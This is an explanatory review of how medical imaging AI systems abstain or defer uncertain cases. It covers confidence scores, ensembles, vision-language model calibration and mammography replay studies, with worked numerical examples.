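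A clean test needs three separate sets of images: one to train the model, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the result. All images of one patient belong in the same set, since otherwise researchers may test the model on patients whose images they used to train it. The brain images carry no patient identifiers, so Alshamlan could not check whether any patient appeared in more than one set.

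### How to compute confidence

A network that chooses among several classes usually ends with the softmax function, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest confidence signal is the highest of these probabilities. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with four classes it can reach about 1.39.

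Alshamlan's rule withheld an answer if the top probability was below 0.6 or the entropy was above 1.0. Three invented images show why having both conditions helps.

| Probabilities of the four classes | Top probability | Entropy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.36, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.76 | Accept |
| 0.62, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12 | 0.62 | 1.08 | Withhold |
| 0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.78 | Withhold |

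For a yes-or-no question, the two signals rank cases in the same order, because entropy then depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5.

Both signals come from a single run of a single network, which may be wrong and still give an extreme probability. Other signals measure whether the answer changes when something small changes. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested a network that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network ran 30 times on each image, each time with different random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Each pixel's score was the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate runs. If every run gives a pixel a probability of 0.5, the pixel is ambiguous, but the score is zero because the runs don't differ. If half the runs give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average is again 0.5, but the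 score is about 0.49 because the runs differ.

Maganti also tried test-time augmentation, which varies the image instead of the network. The network processed six flipped and rotated versions of each photograph, and the variance among its six answers was used to measure uncertainty. When a wrong pixel was compared with a correct one, the wrong pixel had the higher uncertainty about 88% of the time, compared with 72% for dropout. The method also ran about three times as fast as dropout. The advantage may not carry over to other scans, because a retina looks much the same after a quarter turn, but a chest X-ray turned on its side is unlike anything in the usual training set.

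A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks to get its answer, and uses either the entropy of that average or the variance among the networks to measure uncertainty. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) averaged two networks on 917 microscope images of single cells from cervical smears. The pair was about as accurate as the better network alone, but the area under its risk–coverage curve was about half as large (0.0022 against 0.0045). The pair could accept 72.8% of the images before its first error, compared with 18.3% for the single network.

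The pair was also worse calibrated. At full coverage, when it answered every case, it missed 14 abnormal cells, the error that matters most, while the single network missed 10. The error-free 72.8%, about 668 images, doesn't certify any level of risk, because that cutoff is where the first error appeared in the test images. If the threshold had been fixed in advance, that many error-free images would have been enough to certify a selective risk of 0.45%.

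A rejector, a second model trained separately to predict whether the first is right, can replace the fixed threshold. *DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to do this using an ensemble's average confidence and the disagreement among its members. In tests on twelve collections of MRI, X-ray and CT images, it cut the area under the risk–coverage curve by 68.2% on average compared with a standard ensemble.

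That is a large improvement, but how much it matters depends on the initial risk. The same cut would lower the single smear network's average selective risk from 0.45% to about 0.14%, or three fewer errors per 1,000 accepted images. A rejector also has to learn from the first model's mistakes, and a good model provides few examples. The brain-tumour model made only 34 mistakes in 1,000 images.

### Missed disease among the accepted cases

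Accuracy among accepted cases can rise a lot while the model still misses disease. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to classify 6,746 images from inside the stomach and bowel as normal or abnormal. When they split the images randomly between training and testing, the ensemble was right 96.6% of the time, and the most confident quarter of its answers contained no errors.

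In a harder test, they trained the networks only on the 837 images with the most common pixel dimensions and tested them on the 5,909 images of every other size. Accuracy fell to 68.3%. Image size stood in for differences in equipment, but only roughly, because the training set also became much smaller and the mix of findings may have changed.

Accepting only the most confident quarter brought accuracy back up to 85.2%. Specificity among the accepted images was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%. (The paper gives the sensitivity before abstention as 41.7% in one place and 46.1% in another.) These rates can be converted to approximate counts. The ensemble accepted about 1,480 images, of which about 525 were abnormal. It called about 205 of the abnormal images normal and about 15 of the normal images abnormal. So about 18% of its roughly 1,140 confident "normal" answers were wrong.

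Deferring the uncertain images reduced the share of "normal" answers that were wrong from about 32% to nearly one in five. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases", but that is hard to reconcile with an error rate too high for any hospital to leave those images unread.

In their test, entropy was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁶. The difference is certainly not due to chance, but with nearly 6,000 images, even a weak signal produces a tiny p-value. The difference is modest, as a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal.

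Recalibrating the model with temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 17.2% to 3.6% but, as the theory predicts, did not improve its ability to tell normal from abnormal.

The same paper reports a second test, on images of the larynx, with 100% accuracy for the quarter of patients with the most confident predictions. That quarter is about 18 of the 73 patients in the test set, and 18 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with a true error rate as high as 15%.

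### Abstention on one finding at a time

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports* on a chest X-ray system that decides separately for each finding whether to answer. The network gives each finding a probability, and the software withholds the answer if the entropy of that probability is above a threshold. The researchers used either one threshold for all findings or a separate one for each, and set them to defer a chosen share of the answers.

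At 70% coverage, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for the four findings tested on the public collection NIH ChestX-ray14. Balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. Performance also improved when the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another, using two more public collections, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest.

Balanced accuracy can rise because a model misses fewer abnormal images or because it raises fewer false alarms. In the endoscopy test, it rose from 0.646 to 0.798 when the model accepted only 25% of images, but the model still missed almost four in ten of the abnormal images it accepted. Sensitivity for each finding would be more informative for a tool meant to clear films as normal.

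The 70% is also a share of answers, not films. If the software deferred on each of the four findings independently, it would answer all four on only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of films. If the doubtful answers all fell on the same films, it would answer all four on 70%. In the first case, radiologists would still have to open about three films out of four, so they would save very little time even though the software had answered most of the questions.

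### Pixels, lesions and whole cases

Segmentation models outline a vessel, organ or tumour by estimating the probability that each pixel belongs to it. A model can abstain on a pixel, a lesion or a whole case, so coverage can mean the share of pixels, lesions or cases on which it doesn't abstain.

Maganti's vessel-tracing model abstained on individual pixels. Test-time augmentation with a separate threshold for each photograph deferred 25% of the pixels and cut the error rate among the rest by about 80%. Another rule, which multiplied each pixel's uncertainty by one minus the model's confidence in its answer, deferred 12% of the pixels and cut the error rate by 55%. These are good results by the usual measures, but Maganti concedes that scattered pixels may be impractical for a person to review. A clinician would probably look at the whole photograph, and the true coverage would then be zero.

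The average probability inside the model's outline of a lesion could serve as a confidence score, but a lesion the model misses has no outline, and so no score to fall below a threshold. Missed tumours were the usual failure in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut, 2026). The study's larger outside test set contained 908 tumours, 62% of them smaller than one millilitre. The best of its three models, a convolutional network, found 3% of those small tumours and 81% of the tumours above 20 millilitres.

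Kutlu and colleagues trained three models with very different designs on CT scans from the same 103 patients, all treated for liver cancer. They ran the models unchanged on 133 patients from other sources. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two. A perfect match scores 1. The convolutional network averaged 0.685 on unseen patients from the same collection as the training patients and 0.366 on the 118 patients in the larger outside set.

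The three models mostly failed on the same patients, with a correlation of at least 0.84 between any two models' scores across patients. Tumour size explains part of this. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, compared with 31.4% in the larger outside set. Averaging the three models' probabilities did not improve on the best model. If all the models in an ensemble miss the same small tumour, their agreement will make the ensemble look confident even though it is wrong.

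The researchers then let the models abstain on whole cases. The confidence score was the average probability inside the outlined region, and a case with no outline got a score of zero. These are the results for the convolutional network on the 118 patients:

| Coverage | Average Dice | Cases in which the outline missed the tumour entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.366 | 34 of 118 |
| 70% | 0.516 | 6 of 83 |
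| 50% | 0.627 | 0 of 59 |

At 70% coverage, the 35 deferred cases had an average Dice of 0.01, so the confidence score picked out outlines that were almost entirely wrong. Its ranking of cases was close to perfect across all coverage levels. This is the most encouraging result among the tests on unfamiliar images.

This result depends partly on the choice of patients. In 22 of the 118 cases the network drew no outline, and the rule deferred those first. That worked because Kutlu and colleagues had included only patients with a tumour, so an empty result was always a mistake. In a hospital, many patients scanned for other reasons have no liver tumour. An empty result is then correct, but the same rule would still send those scans to a radiologist.

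A score for the whole case can also hide a missed lesion. Patients in the larger outside set had a median of five tumours. If the network outlines one large tumour with high probability and misses four small ones, the case gets a high confidence score and the software accepts it.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar images

One of the three liver models, a transformer called SwinUNETR, was as confident when it failed as when it succeeded. When its outline missed the tumour entirely, the highest probability it assigned anywhere in the scan averaged about 0.98. The other two models averaged between 0.41 and 0.46 when they missed the tumour entirely. In one patient with a large liver tumour, SwinUNETR outlined the spleen instead of the tumour, with a probability that reached 0.999.

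Abstention therefore improved the transformer's results much less. At 50% coverage its average Dice was 0.392, against 0.627 for the convolutional network. The three models had the same training patients and the same test patients, so a good result for one model's confidence is little evidence that another's will be good. The transformer was trained with a different optimiser from the other two, and Kutlu and colleagues accept that the training method may explain its weaker result as much as the design does.

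A threshold can also accept a different share of cases when applied to a new dataset. Kutlu and colleagues set thresholds to accept 70% of cases in the smaller outside set, which had only 15 patients, and applied them to the larger one. The transformer accepted 40.7%, which in a hospital would mean almost twice as many deferred cases as planned. The other two models accepted 8 to 13 percentage points more than their targets. Kutlu and colleagues describe this as good behaviour, and average Dice did improve. But a hospital that wanted a reader to review the least certain 30% of cases would have had considerably fewer reviewed with these two models.

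Distribution shift doesn't always make the ranking unreliable. When Maganti moved the vessel-tracing model to two other collections of retinal photographs, its Dice score fell by 6.5 points, but its uncertainty still ranked a wrong pixel above a correct one at least 83% of the time. It is hard to predict whether the ranking will remain reliable at a given hospital, so it seems best to repeat the ranking test on local cases with known diagnoses before switching abstention on, and again after a change of scanner.

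### Patients for whom abstention works less well

The average result can improve while the result for a small group gets worse. In the invented figures below, a model's errors in a large group have low confidence, but most of its errors in a small group have high confidence.

| | Patients | Errors before abstention | Accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 90 (10%) | 720 | 14 (1.9%) |
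| Small group | 100 | 40 (40%) | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 790 | 49 (6.2%) |

The overall error rate falls by half, but the small group's rises from 40% to 50%. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) reported this pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five collections of images and texts. One was a set of chest X-rays in which fluid around the lung tended to appear alongside a visible medical device. A network can learn to look for the device, and may then confidently report no fluid in a patient who has fluid but no device. When the researchers trained models that were about equally accurate in all groups, abstention helped every group. This suggests closing the accuracy gap before adding abstention.

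*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that use several kinds of data to recognise a range of conditions in intensive-care patients. Letting the models abstain could make performance substantially worse, even for models that did well on the standard measures. The models were often uncertain when they were right and certain when they were wrong, especially for conditions with few examples in the data.

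Suppose 100 of 5,000 patients have a rare condition. The model gives 50 of them a probability of 0.6 and the other 50 a probability of 0.05, and it gives every healthy patient 0.01. It finds half the cases. If it abstains whenever the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, it defers the 50 cases it had found and keeps the 50 it had missed. Sensitivity among accepted patients drops from 50% to zero, while accuracy stays at 99%. Lopez and colleagues warn that aggregate measures can hide such failures.

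These tests compared conditions, not groups of patients, and much of the other recent imaging evidence has the same limitation. In the endoscopy test, average entropy was 0.08 for severe inflammation of the gullet and 0.54 for the mildest grade of ulcerative colitis, so the ensemble would mostly defer patients with subtle disease, which is probably the right outcome. But neither the endoscopy images nor the brain-tumour images are grouped by patient, so it is hard to check whether older people or women, for example, are deferred more often or get more wrong answers among their accepted cases.

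### Unusual case mixes and the missing reader

Collections of stored images usually contain far more disease than a clinic sees. In the smear collection, 74% of the cells are abnormal, whereas most cells a screening laboratory receives are normal. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6% for mammography software that tells the reader how reliable its interpretation is. If 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, calling every one normal would give a negative predictive value of 99%, so the test set must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers. Selective risk and coverage measured on such a collection do not carry over to a screening programme, where easy normal images are much more common.

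These tests also have no clinician read the deferred cases, so Alshamlan's 18 withheld images count as neither right nor wrong. If a radiologist named the tumour correctly in all of them, the model and the radiologist together would make 22 errors in 1,000. If the radiologist made the same 12 mistakes as the model, the total would be 34, and abstention would have added work without preventing any errors.

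When the model accepts few images, the overall error rate depends mostly on the doctor who reads the rest. In the harder endoscopy test, the ensemble made about 220 errors on the quarter of images it accepted and deferred about 4,430. If a doctor misread 10% of the deferred images, the overall error rate would be about 11%. If the doctor misread 25%, it would be over 22%. A doctor's usual error rate is not a safe guide here, because the deferred images are harder than average. Many show mild colitis, which experts grade inconsistently. The doctor would also know that the software had declined to answer, and a test on stored images cannot show how that would affect the doctor's reading.

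## Tests of vision-language models on medical images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. The same model can answer questions about chest X-rays, microscope slides and photographs of skin, so a hospital doesn't need a separate classifier for each finding. But the model's confidence in an answer is harder to measure than a classifier's, and in tests so far, confidence measures have rarely been reliable enough to show which answers a clinician can leave unchecked.

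### Three ways to get a confidence score

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, whereas an image classifier scores a fixed list of classes. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of the token "yes" works much like a classifier's score. Open questions are harder because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "cardiomegaly" and "the heart is enlarged". A low probability may mean that the diagnosis is doubtful, or only that the model could have worded it differently.

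Researchers get a confidence score in three main ways:

- They average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This needs no extra computation, but a clinician using a chat window can't see these probabilities.
- They ask the model to rate itself, usually by writing a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is just more generated text, and nothing ties it to the chance of being right. In a variant called P(True), the model receives its own answer with the question of whether it is correct, and the software reads the probability of "yes".
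- They train a probe, a small second model that reads the first model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### What local labels can certify

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine scores on five general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. Two scores came from token probabilities, three from questioning the model, and four from probes trained on questions about everyday photographs. The medical questions came from three public benchmarks: SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray images), PATH-VQA (pathology images) and GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions on many kinds of medical image). Another AI model, gpt-5-mini, marked the answers. Its marks matched a human annotator's on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers, but no clinician checked the marking.

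The researchers used half the questions to certify thresholds with Learn-then-Test and the other half to measure coverage. Their main tolerance was 20%, so up to one in five accepted answers could be wrong. They call this figure illustrative, and it is far looser than the 1% or 0.1% that a screening programme might set.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy of the five models | Certified coverage, best score with no medical training | Certified coverage, best retrained probe |
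|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 60.9% | 11.5% | 37.6% (1,000 labels) |
| GMAI-MMBench | 47.2% | 7.1% | 9.3% (2,500 labels) |
| PATH-VQA | 39.5% | 0% | 11.4% (2,500 labels) |

These figures are pooled, so one threshold has to work for the answers of all five models together. A hospital would normally use one model and certify it alone, which can give much higher coverage. On SLAKE, the best score for each of the three most accurate models certified between 47.8% and 54.6% of that model's answers. InternVL3.5-14B answered 72.3% of the questions correctly before any abstention, so its threshold only had to lower the error rate from about 28% to 20%. LLaVA-NeXT-13B started with an error rate of about 52%, and no score could certify any of its answers. On PATH-VQA, where no model reached 47% accuracy, none of the five could be certified without retraining.

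Local labels can be used to retrain a probe as well as to set its threshold. Using 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions to set the threshold of a probe called BICR gave a pooled certified coverage of 6.8%. Using 500 of them to retrain the probe and the other 500 to set the threshold gave 37.6%. But retraining can lower coverage when there are few labels and the original score is already good. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a certified coverage of 48.7% with the original BICR probe and 5.1% after retraining, which left only 250 questions for the certificate.

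At a tolerance of 10%, no pooled threshold passed in the main comparison, with or without retraining. InternVL3.5-14B alone reached 26.9% on SLAKE. At 5%, no threshold passed for any model, because the scores didn't separate out a large enough group of nearly faultless answers. A shortage of labels doesn't fully explain this result. Under the bound used for single models, about 170 accepted answers without an error would have been enough to certify 5%, and the largest label sets had 2,500 questions.

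The pooled test also shows that a certificate can fail if researchers treat related answers as independent. All five models answered each of the 1,047 SLAKE calibration questions, and their answers to a question are related because an easy question is easy for most of the models. When the researchers treated every answer as independent, the certified coverage for the original BICR probe rose from 6.0% to 26.9%. But on the test questions, the average error rate per question was 20.9%, above the limit that the certificate was supposed to guarantee.

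Questions about the same image are related too, and SLAKE has nearly twelve per image. When the researchers counted images instead of questions, no score without medical training certified anything on SLAKE, but the retrained BICR probe still certified 30.6%. The stricter count applies to a hospital that wants a guarantee covering new images.

Skipping certification gives worse results. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, chosen without labels, more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, probe and benchmark that had any accepted answers. In one combination, 72% were wrong.

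### Stated confidence as a routing signal

Clinicians usually see only the confidence number that the model writes. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this number could be used to decide which images go to a specialist. Between June and October 2026, they ran two models with the same prompt on 10,004 small images of stained bowel tissue, each showing one of nine tissue types. MedGemma-27b-it is tuned on medical data, and Gemma-3-27b-it is the general model it was built from. In a simulated service, the 15% of images with the lowest confidence went to a specialist and the software confirmed the rest automatically.

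MedGemma's accuracy was 40.7% on the automatically confirmed images and 40.6% on all images. It gave 96% of images the same confidence score, 95, so the scores could barely rank them. Gemma-3 used nine different scores, and its accuracy rose from 35.5% on all images to 40.4% on the confirmed ones. Its confidence was therefore informative, unlike MedGemma's, but routing only raised its accuracy to about MedGemma's level. About six in ten automatically confirmed answers were wrong with either model. On a second collection of images from other patients, the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier trained for the task rose from 91.1% to 96.3% with the same specialist budget.

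MedGemma's token probabilities were no better. On the second collection, routing by them did slightly worse than random routing, partly because the model gave high probabilities to "smooth muscle", an answer that was right only 13% of the time.

Whether MedGemma's stated confidence fails depends on the prompt. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen theirs for its classification performance. Adding an instruction to lower the confidence in ambiguous cases reduced the average only from 0.952 to 0.951. With a restructured prompt that included reasoning steps and rules for telling similar tissues apart, confidence was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but only 27.4% of the answers were right.

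Agreement between prompts was more useful. MedGemma gave the same label with all five versions of the prompt for about 11% of the images, and it was right on 78% of these. But this takes five queries per image, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the restructured prompt.

A model's stated confidence can also mean different things in different groups of patients. In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues asked eight open models whether single brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. They used 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. On the glioma slices, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% for any model, even though the researchers searched for the best threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% error limit,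 Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the slices, and every other model's for at most 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave, averaging about 0.97 for "tumour" and 0.91 for "no tumour" whether or not the answer was right. Among the glioma patients, 70% of slices showed annotated disease and 83% of the model's "tumour" answers were right, so more confident answers were more often right. Among the healthy volunteers, the relationship reversed because every "tumour" answer was wrong. At a tolerance of 20%, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence covered 51.9% of the glioma slices, while the best confidence threshold covered 48.3%.

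A hospital that validated a vision-language model only on healthy volunteers could choose one that misses tumours. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the volunteers without deferring anything, because it rarely answered "tumour", but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients.

The labels in this test are imperfect because annotators outlined the disease using several kinds of scan, and some of it may not be visible on the single slice the model received. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the search with four models, using only slices that had large lesions or were well away from any lesion, but still could not reach the 5% target.

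### Whether the answer depends on the image

A question such as "Is there a polyp?" already hints at the answer, so a model can do fairly well without using the image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced every image with a black one, their five models lost 60.9% of their previously correct answers, so most of those answers depended on the image.

The confidence scores depended less on the image. A simple classifier trained on local labels, and given only the question text and basic details of the benchmark, ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any of the four original probes. It had learned which kinds of question the models usually get right.

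The researchers also replaced the images for 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions with unrelated everyday photographs, three for each question, and identified the answers that never changed. These answers were less accurate, so a calibrated score should have been about 1.7 percentage points lower for them. Of the nine scores, only P(True) was significantly lower, by 1.4 points. Two of the four probes were about 2 points higher. A gap of 1.7 points matters little on this benchmark, but a high score is not evidence that the model used the image.

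If the finding is hidden, the model should decline to answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers masked the main lesion in 200 skin images. When asked directly for a diagnosis, MedGemma-4B failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked for a description first, it abstained in 72% of cases. A prompt could raise the abstention rate by making the model abstain more often on every image, so the 72% needs to be compared with the rate when the lesion is visible.

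### Look-alike pairs and conflicting comparisons

MediConfusion, a benchmark of 176 pairs of similar-looking medical images, tests whether a model can tell the images in each pair apart. Both images come with the same question and the same two answer choices, but the correct answers differ. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and a model that always gives both images the same answer would score zero.

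Patel and Patel (2026), in *DoubleTake*, propose a method for such cases that can abstain when the evidence conflicts:

1. The software retrieves three reference images from a bank of published medical images. One is as similar as possible to the image in question, and the other two are plausible alternatives that differ from that closest match.
2. The model compares the image with each reference in turn. Each comparison gives a vote for answer A, answer B or neither, with a confidence from 0 to 100.
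3. The software adds up the confidence behind each answer. If the total is below 50, it abstains. If one answer leads by at least 30, it accepts that answer.
4. If the lead is smaller, as with votes of 80 for A and 70 for B, the model rereads its written notes on the comparisons and either settles the conflict or abstains.
5. If both images in a pair received the same answer, or either result was close, the model examines the two images together and may change its answers.

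In results published in February 2026, the method raised the share of pairs answered correctly from 18.8% to 27.8% with GPT-4o, from 21.7% to 33.0% with o1, and from 29.5% to 43.8% (52 to 77 pairs) with Gemini 2.0 Pro. All three models are now old. With Gemini, the system abstained only 3.7% of the time, so abstention can't account for much of the gain.

Most of the improvement depends on examining the two images together. Without that step, Gemini got 49 pairs right, slightly fewer than when it answered directly. A radiologist's list of scans doesn't include a look-alike for each one, and Patel and Patel acknowledge that other settings may lack such pairs.

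### The newest models and erased findings

In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) ran nine commercial models on 31 October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model could answer the question, refer the case if the finding was uncertain, or ask for clarification if the image was unusable. Editing software erased the finding, such as a polyp or a breast mass, from 219 images and filled the gap with artificial tissue. For comparison, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in another copy of each image, leaving the finding intact.

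When the finding was present, the models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of images. They also reported the finding on many images from which the software had erased it: 41% for Gemini 4 Argon, 52% for Claude Fable 5.1, 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 62% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate among the nine models. Neither a more cautious prompt nor the highest reasoning setting solved the problem. In a smaller test of three of the models under six conditions, the rate stayed between 37% and 66%.

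Some of these reports may not be errors. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images were edited, still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The editing may have left traces of the disease, or signs of it may have remained outside the edited area. In colonoscopy, however, the trainees reported findings about as rarely on erased images as on healthy ones, although they read only six of each. On the 83 colonoscopy images in the full test, the commercial models together reported 45% of the erased polyps and 96% of the real ones. The models also reported a finding on 9% to 31% of unedited healthy images, where imperfect erasure can't be the cause.

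Gurram also trained a much smaller model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind. The model reported only 9.6% of the erased findings, but its stated confidence was worse at separating its correct answers from its errors than that of the commercial models, with an area under the risk–coverage curve of 0.065 against 0.020 to 0.033. In a later test on 48 X-rays with a pneumothorax, it answered "no" for every one with a probability close to 1, so no practical confidence threshold would have sent them to a radiologist. Its initial training had included only four images with a pneumothorax.

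An abstention rule can only partly compensate for a weak signal. Suppose the best possible rule based on a model's confidence declines 60% of the erased images and 20% of the comparison images, a gap of 40 percentage points. No other rule using the same confidence can widen that gap. Gurram screened 270 decision rules on versions of the small model. Some achieved a better overall score by referring more cases, but none passed a preset test for separating erased findings from intact ones.

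## Replays of past screening: simulated sharing of cases between AI and radiologists

When an AI is tested on stored images, no radiologist reads the cases it defers. But screening programmes have records of what radiologists decided at each past examination, and usually of whether the woman turned out to have cancer. A replay study uses these records to estimate how a service would have performed if an AI had decided some of the cases.

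### How a replay works

Researchers run the AI on past examinations. When the AI is confident enough, they use its answer as the decision. Otherwise, they use the decision the radiologists made at the time. They then compare the cancers found, recalls and workload in this simulation with the real totals.

Suppose radiologists once screened 10,000 women, recalled 240 and found 67 cancers. In the simulation, the AI accepts 4,000 of these examinations and recalls 45 of the women, 26 of whom have cancer. For the other 6,000 women, the simulation uses the radiologists' recorded decisions, which led to 195 recalls and 40 detected cancers. The simulated service therefore makes the same 240 recalls and finds 66 cancers, one fewer than before, while radiologists read 40% fewer examinations.

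A replay puts no patient at risk and can cover enough examinations to include a useful number of cancers. But it assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions on the deferred cases in the new service, and that researchers know which women had cancer among those only the AI would have recalled.

### Decision referral and CoDoC

An early system, *MAMMO* (2018), learned which mammograms a radiologist could skip. It mostly selected mammograms from women at lower risk, such as younger women and those with less dense breasts, but its data came mainly from women a screening programme had already recalled.

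*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary screening records from eight German sites. Its approach, decision referral, uses one threshold for clearing examinations and another for warnings, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Vara MG later used two such thresholds as well. The software's maker, Vara, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

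The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers weighted the results to match the real mix of cases in the programme.

| | Normal examinations cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
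| Decision referral, more clearing and fewer warnings | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, less clearing and more warnings | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall, but in the main setting the two together were better than either alone. The extra sensitivity came from cancers that one reader missed and the other found. Such cancers are common. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that 23% of screen-detected cancers in Norway were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. Assuming at least one reader flagged each cancer, the average reader found about 88% of them, close to the German figure.

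The replay compares decision referral with a single reader, before the consensus conference. Sensitivity is measured against the cancers that double reading found, so double reading scores 100% by definition. The replay does not show that decision referral could match a whole double-reading programme. Eisemann and colleagues later studied decision referral in live use in PRAIM.

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying different pairs on past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that instead estimates at each AI score whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's internal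 workings, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

Few past cases have any particular score, and very few of those are cancers. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with a large set of training cases, but it beat the simple threshold search when there were fewer than about 1,000.

The UK replay covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC sent uncertain cases to ordinary double reading. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, sensitivity was 68.3% with CoDoC and 67.6% without it, and the number of human readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% drop in false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research purely theoretical because it used only historical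 data.

### The Dutch replay of 41,469 examinations

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested whether a separate measure of uncertainty could be used to decide which mammograms need a radiologist. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that they used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, performed at a screening unit in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were interval cancers.

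In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the AI scored each suspicious region and combined the scores into a probability of malignancy for the whole examination. The researchers compared eight uncertainty measures, which used either repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout or the probability itself, and covered either the most suspicious region or all regions. Three let the AI decide some examinations without worsening recall or detection. The best was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region.

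The researchers split the women into two equal groups and used the first to set two thresholds. If uncertainty was above its threshold, the examination went to double reading whatever the malignancy score. Otherwise the malignancy score alone decided whether to recall the woman. They looked for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while keeping detection at least as high, and recall at least as low, as with double reading. The second group gave these results:

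| | Double reading | AI with deferral | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 52.8 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 | Similar, by design |

The AI decided 38% of examinations with almost no change in recall or detection, but letting it decide every case would have more than doubled recalls. Under a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the examinations with the highest malignancy scores, they had to read 91.1% of examinations to get similar results. The second group contained about 20,700 examinations, so the difference in detection is about two cancers, and the replay can't rule out a somewhat larger loss.

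The uncertainty measure picked out the examinations that the AI read less well. The AI's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. The AUC is the chance that a random examination with cancer scores higher than a random one without. At matched specificity, the AI's sensitivity on the certain examinations was 85.4%, against 88.9% for double reading. The prevalence figures imply only about 77 cancers in that group, so the gap is about three cancers and could easily be due to chance.

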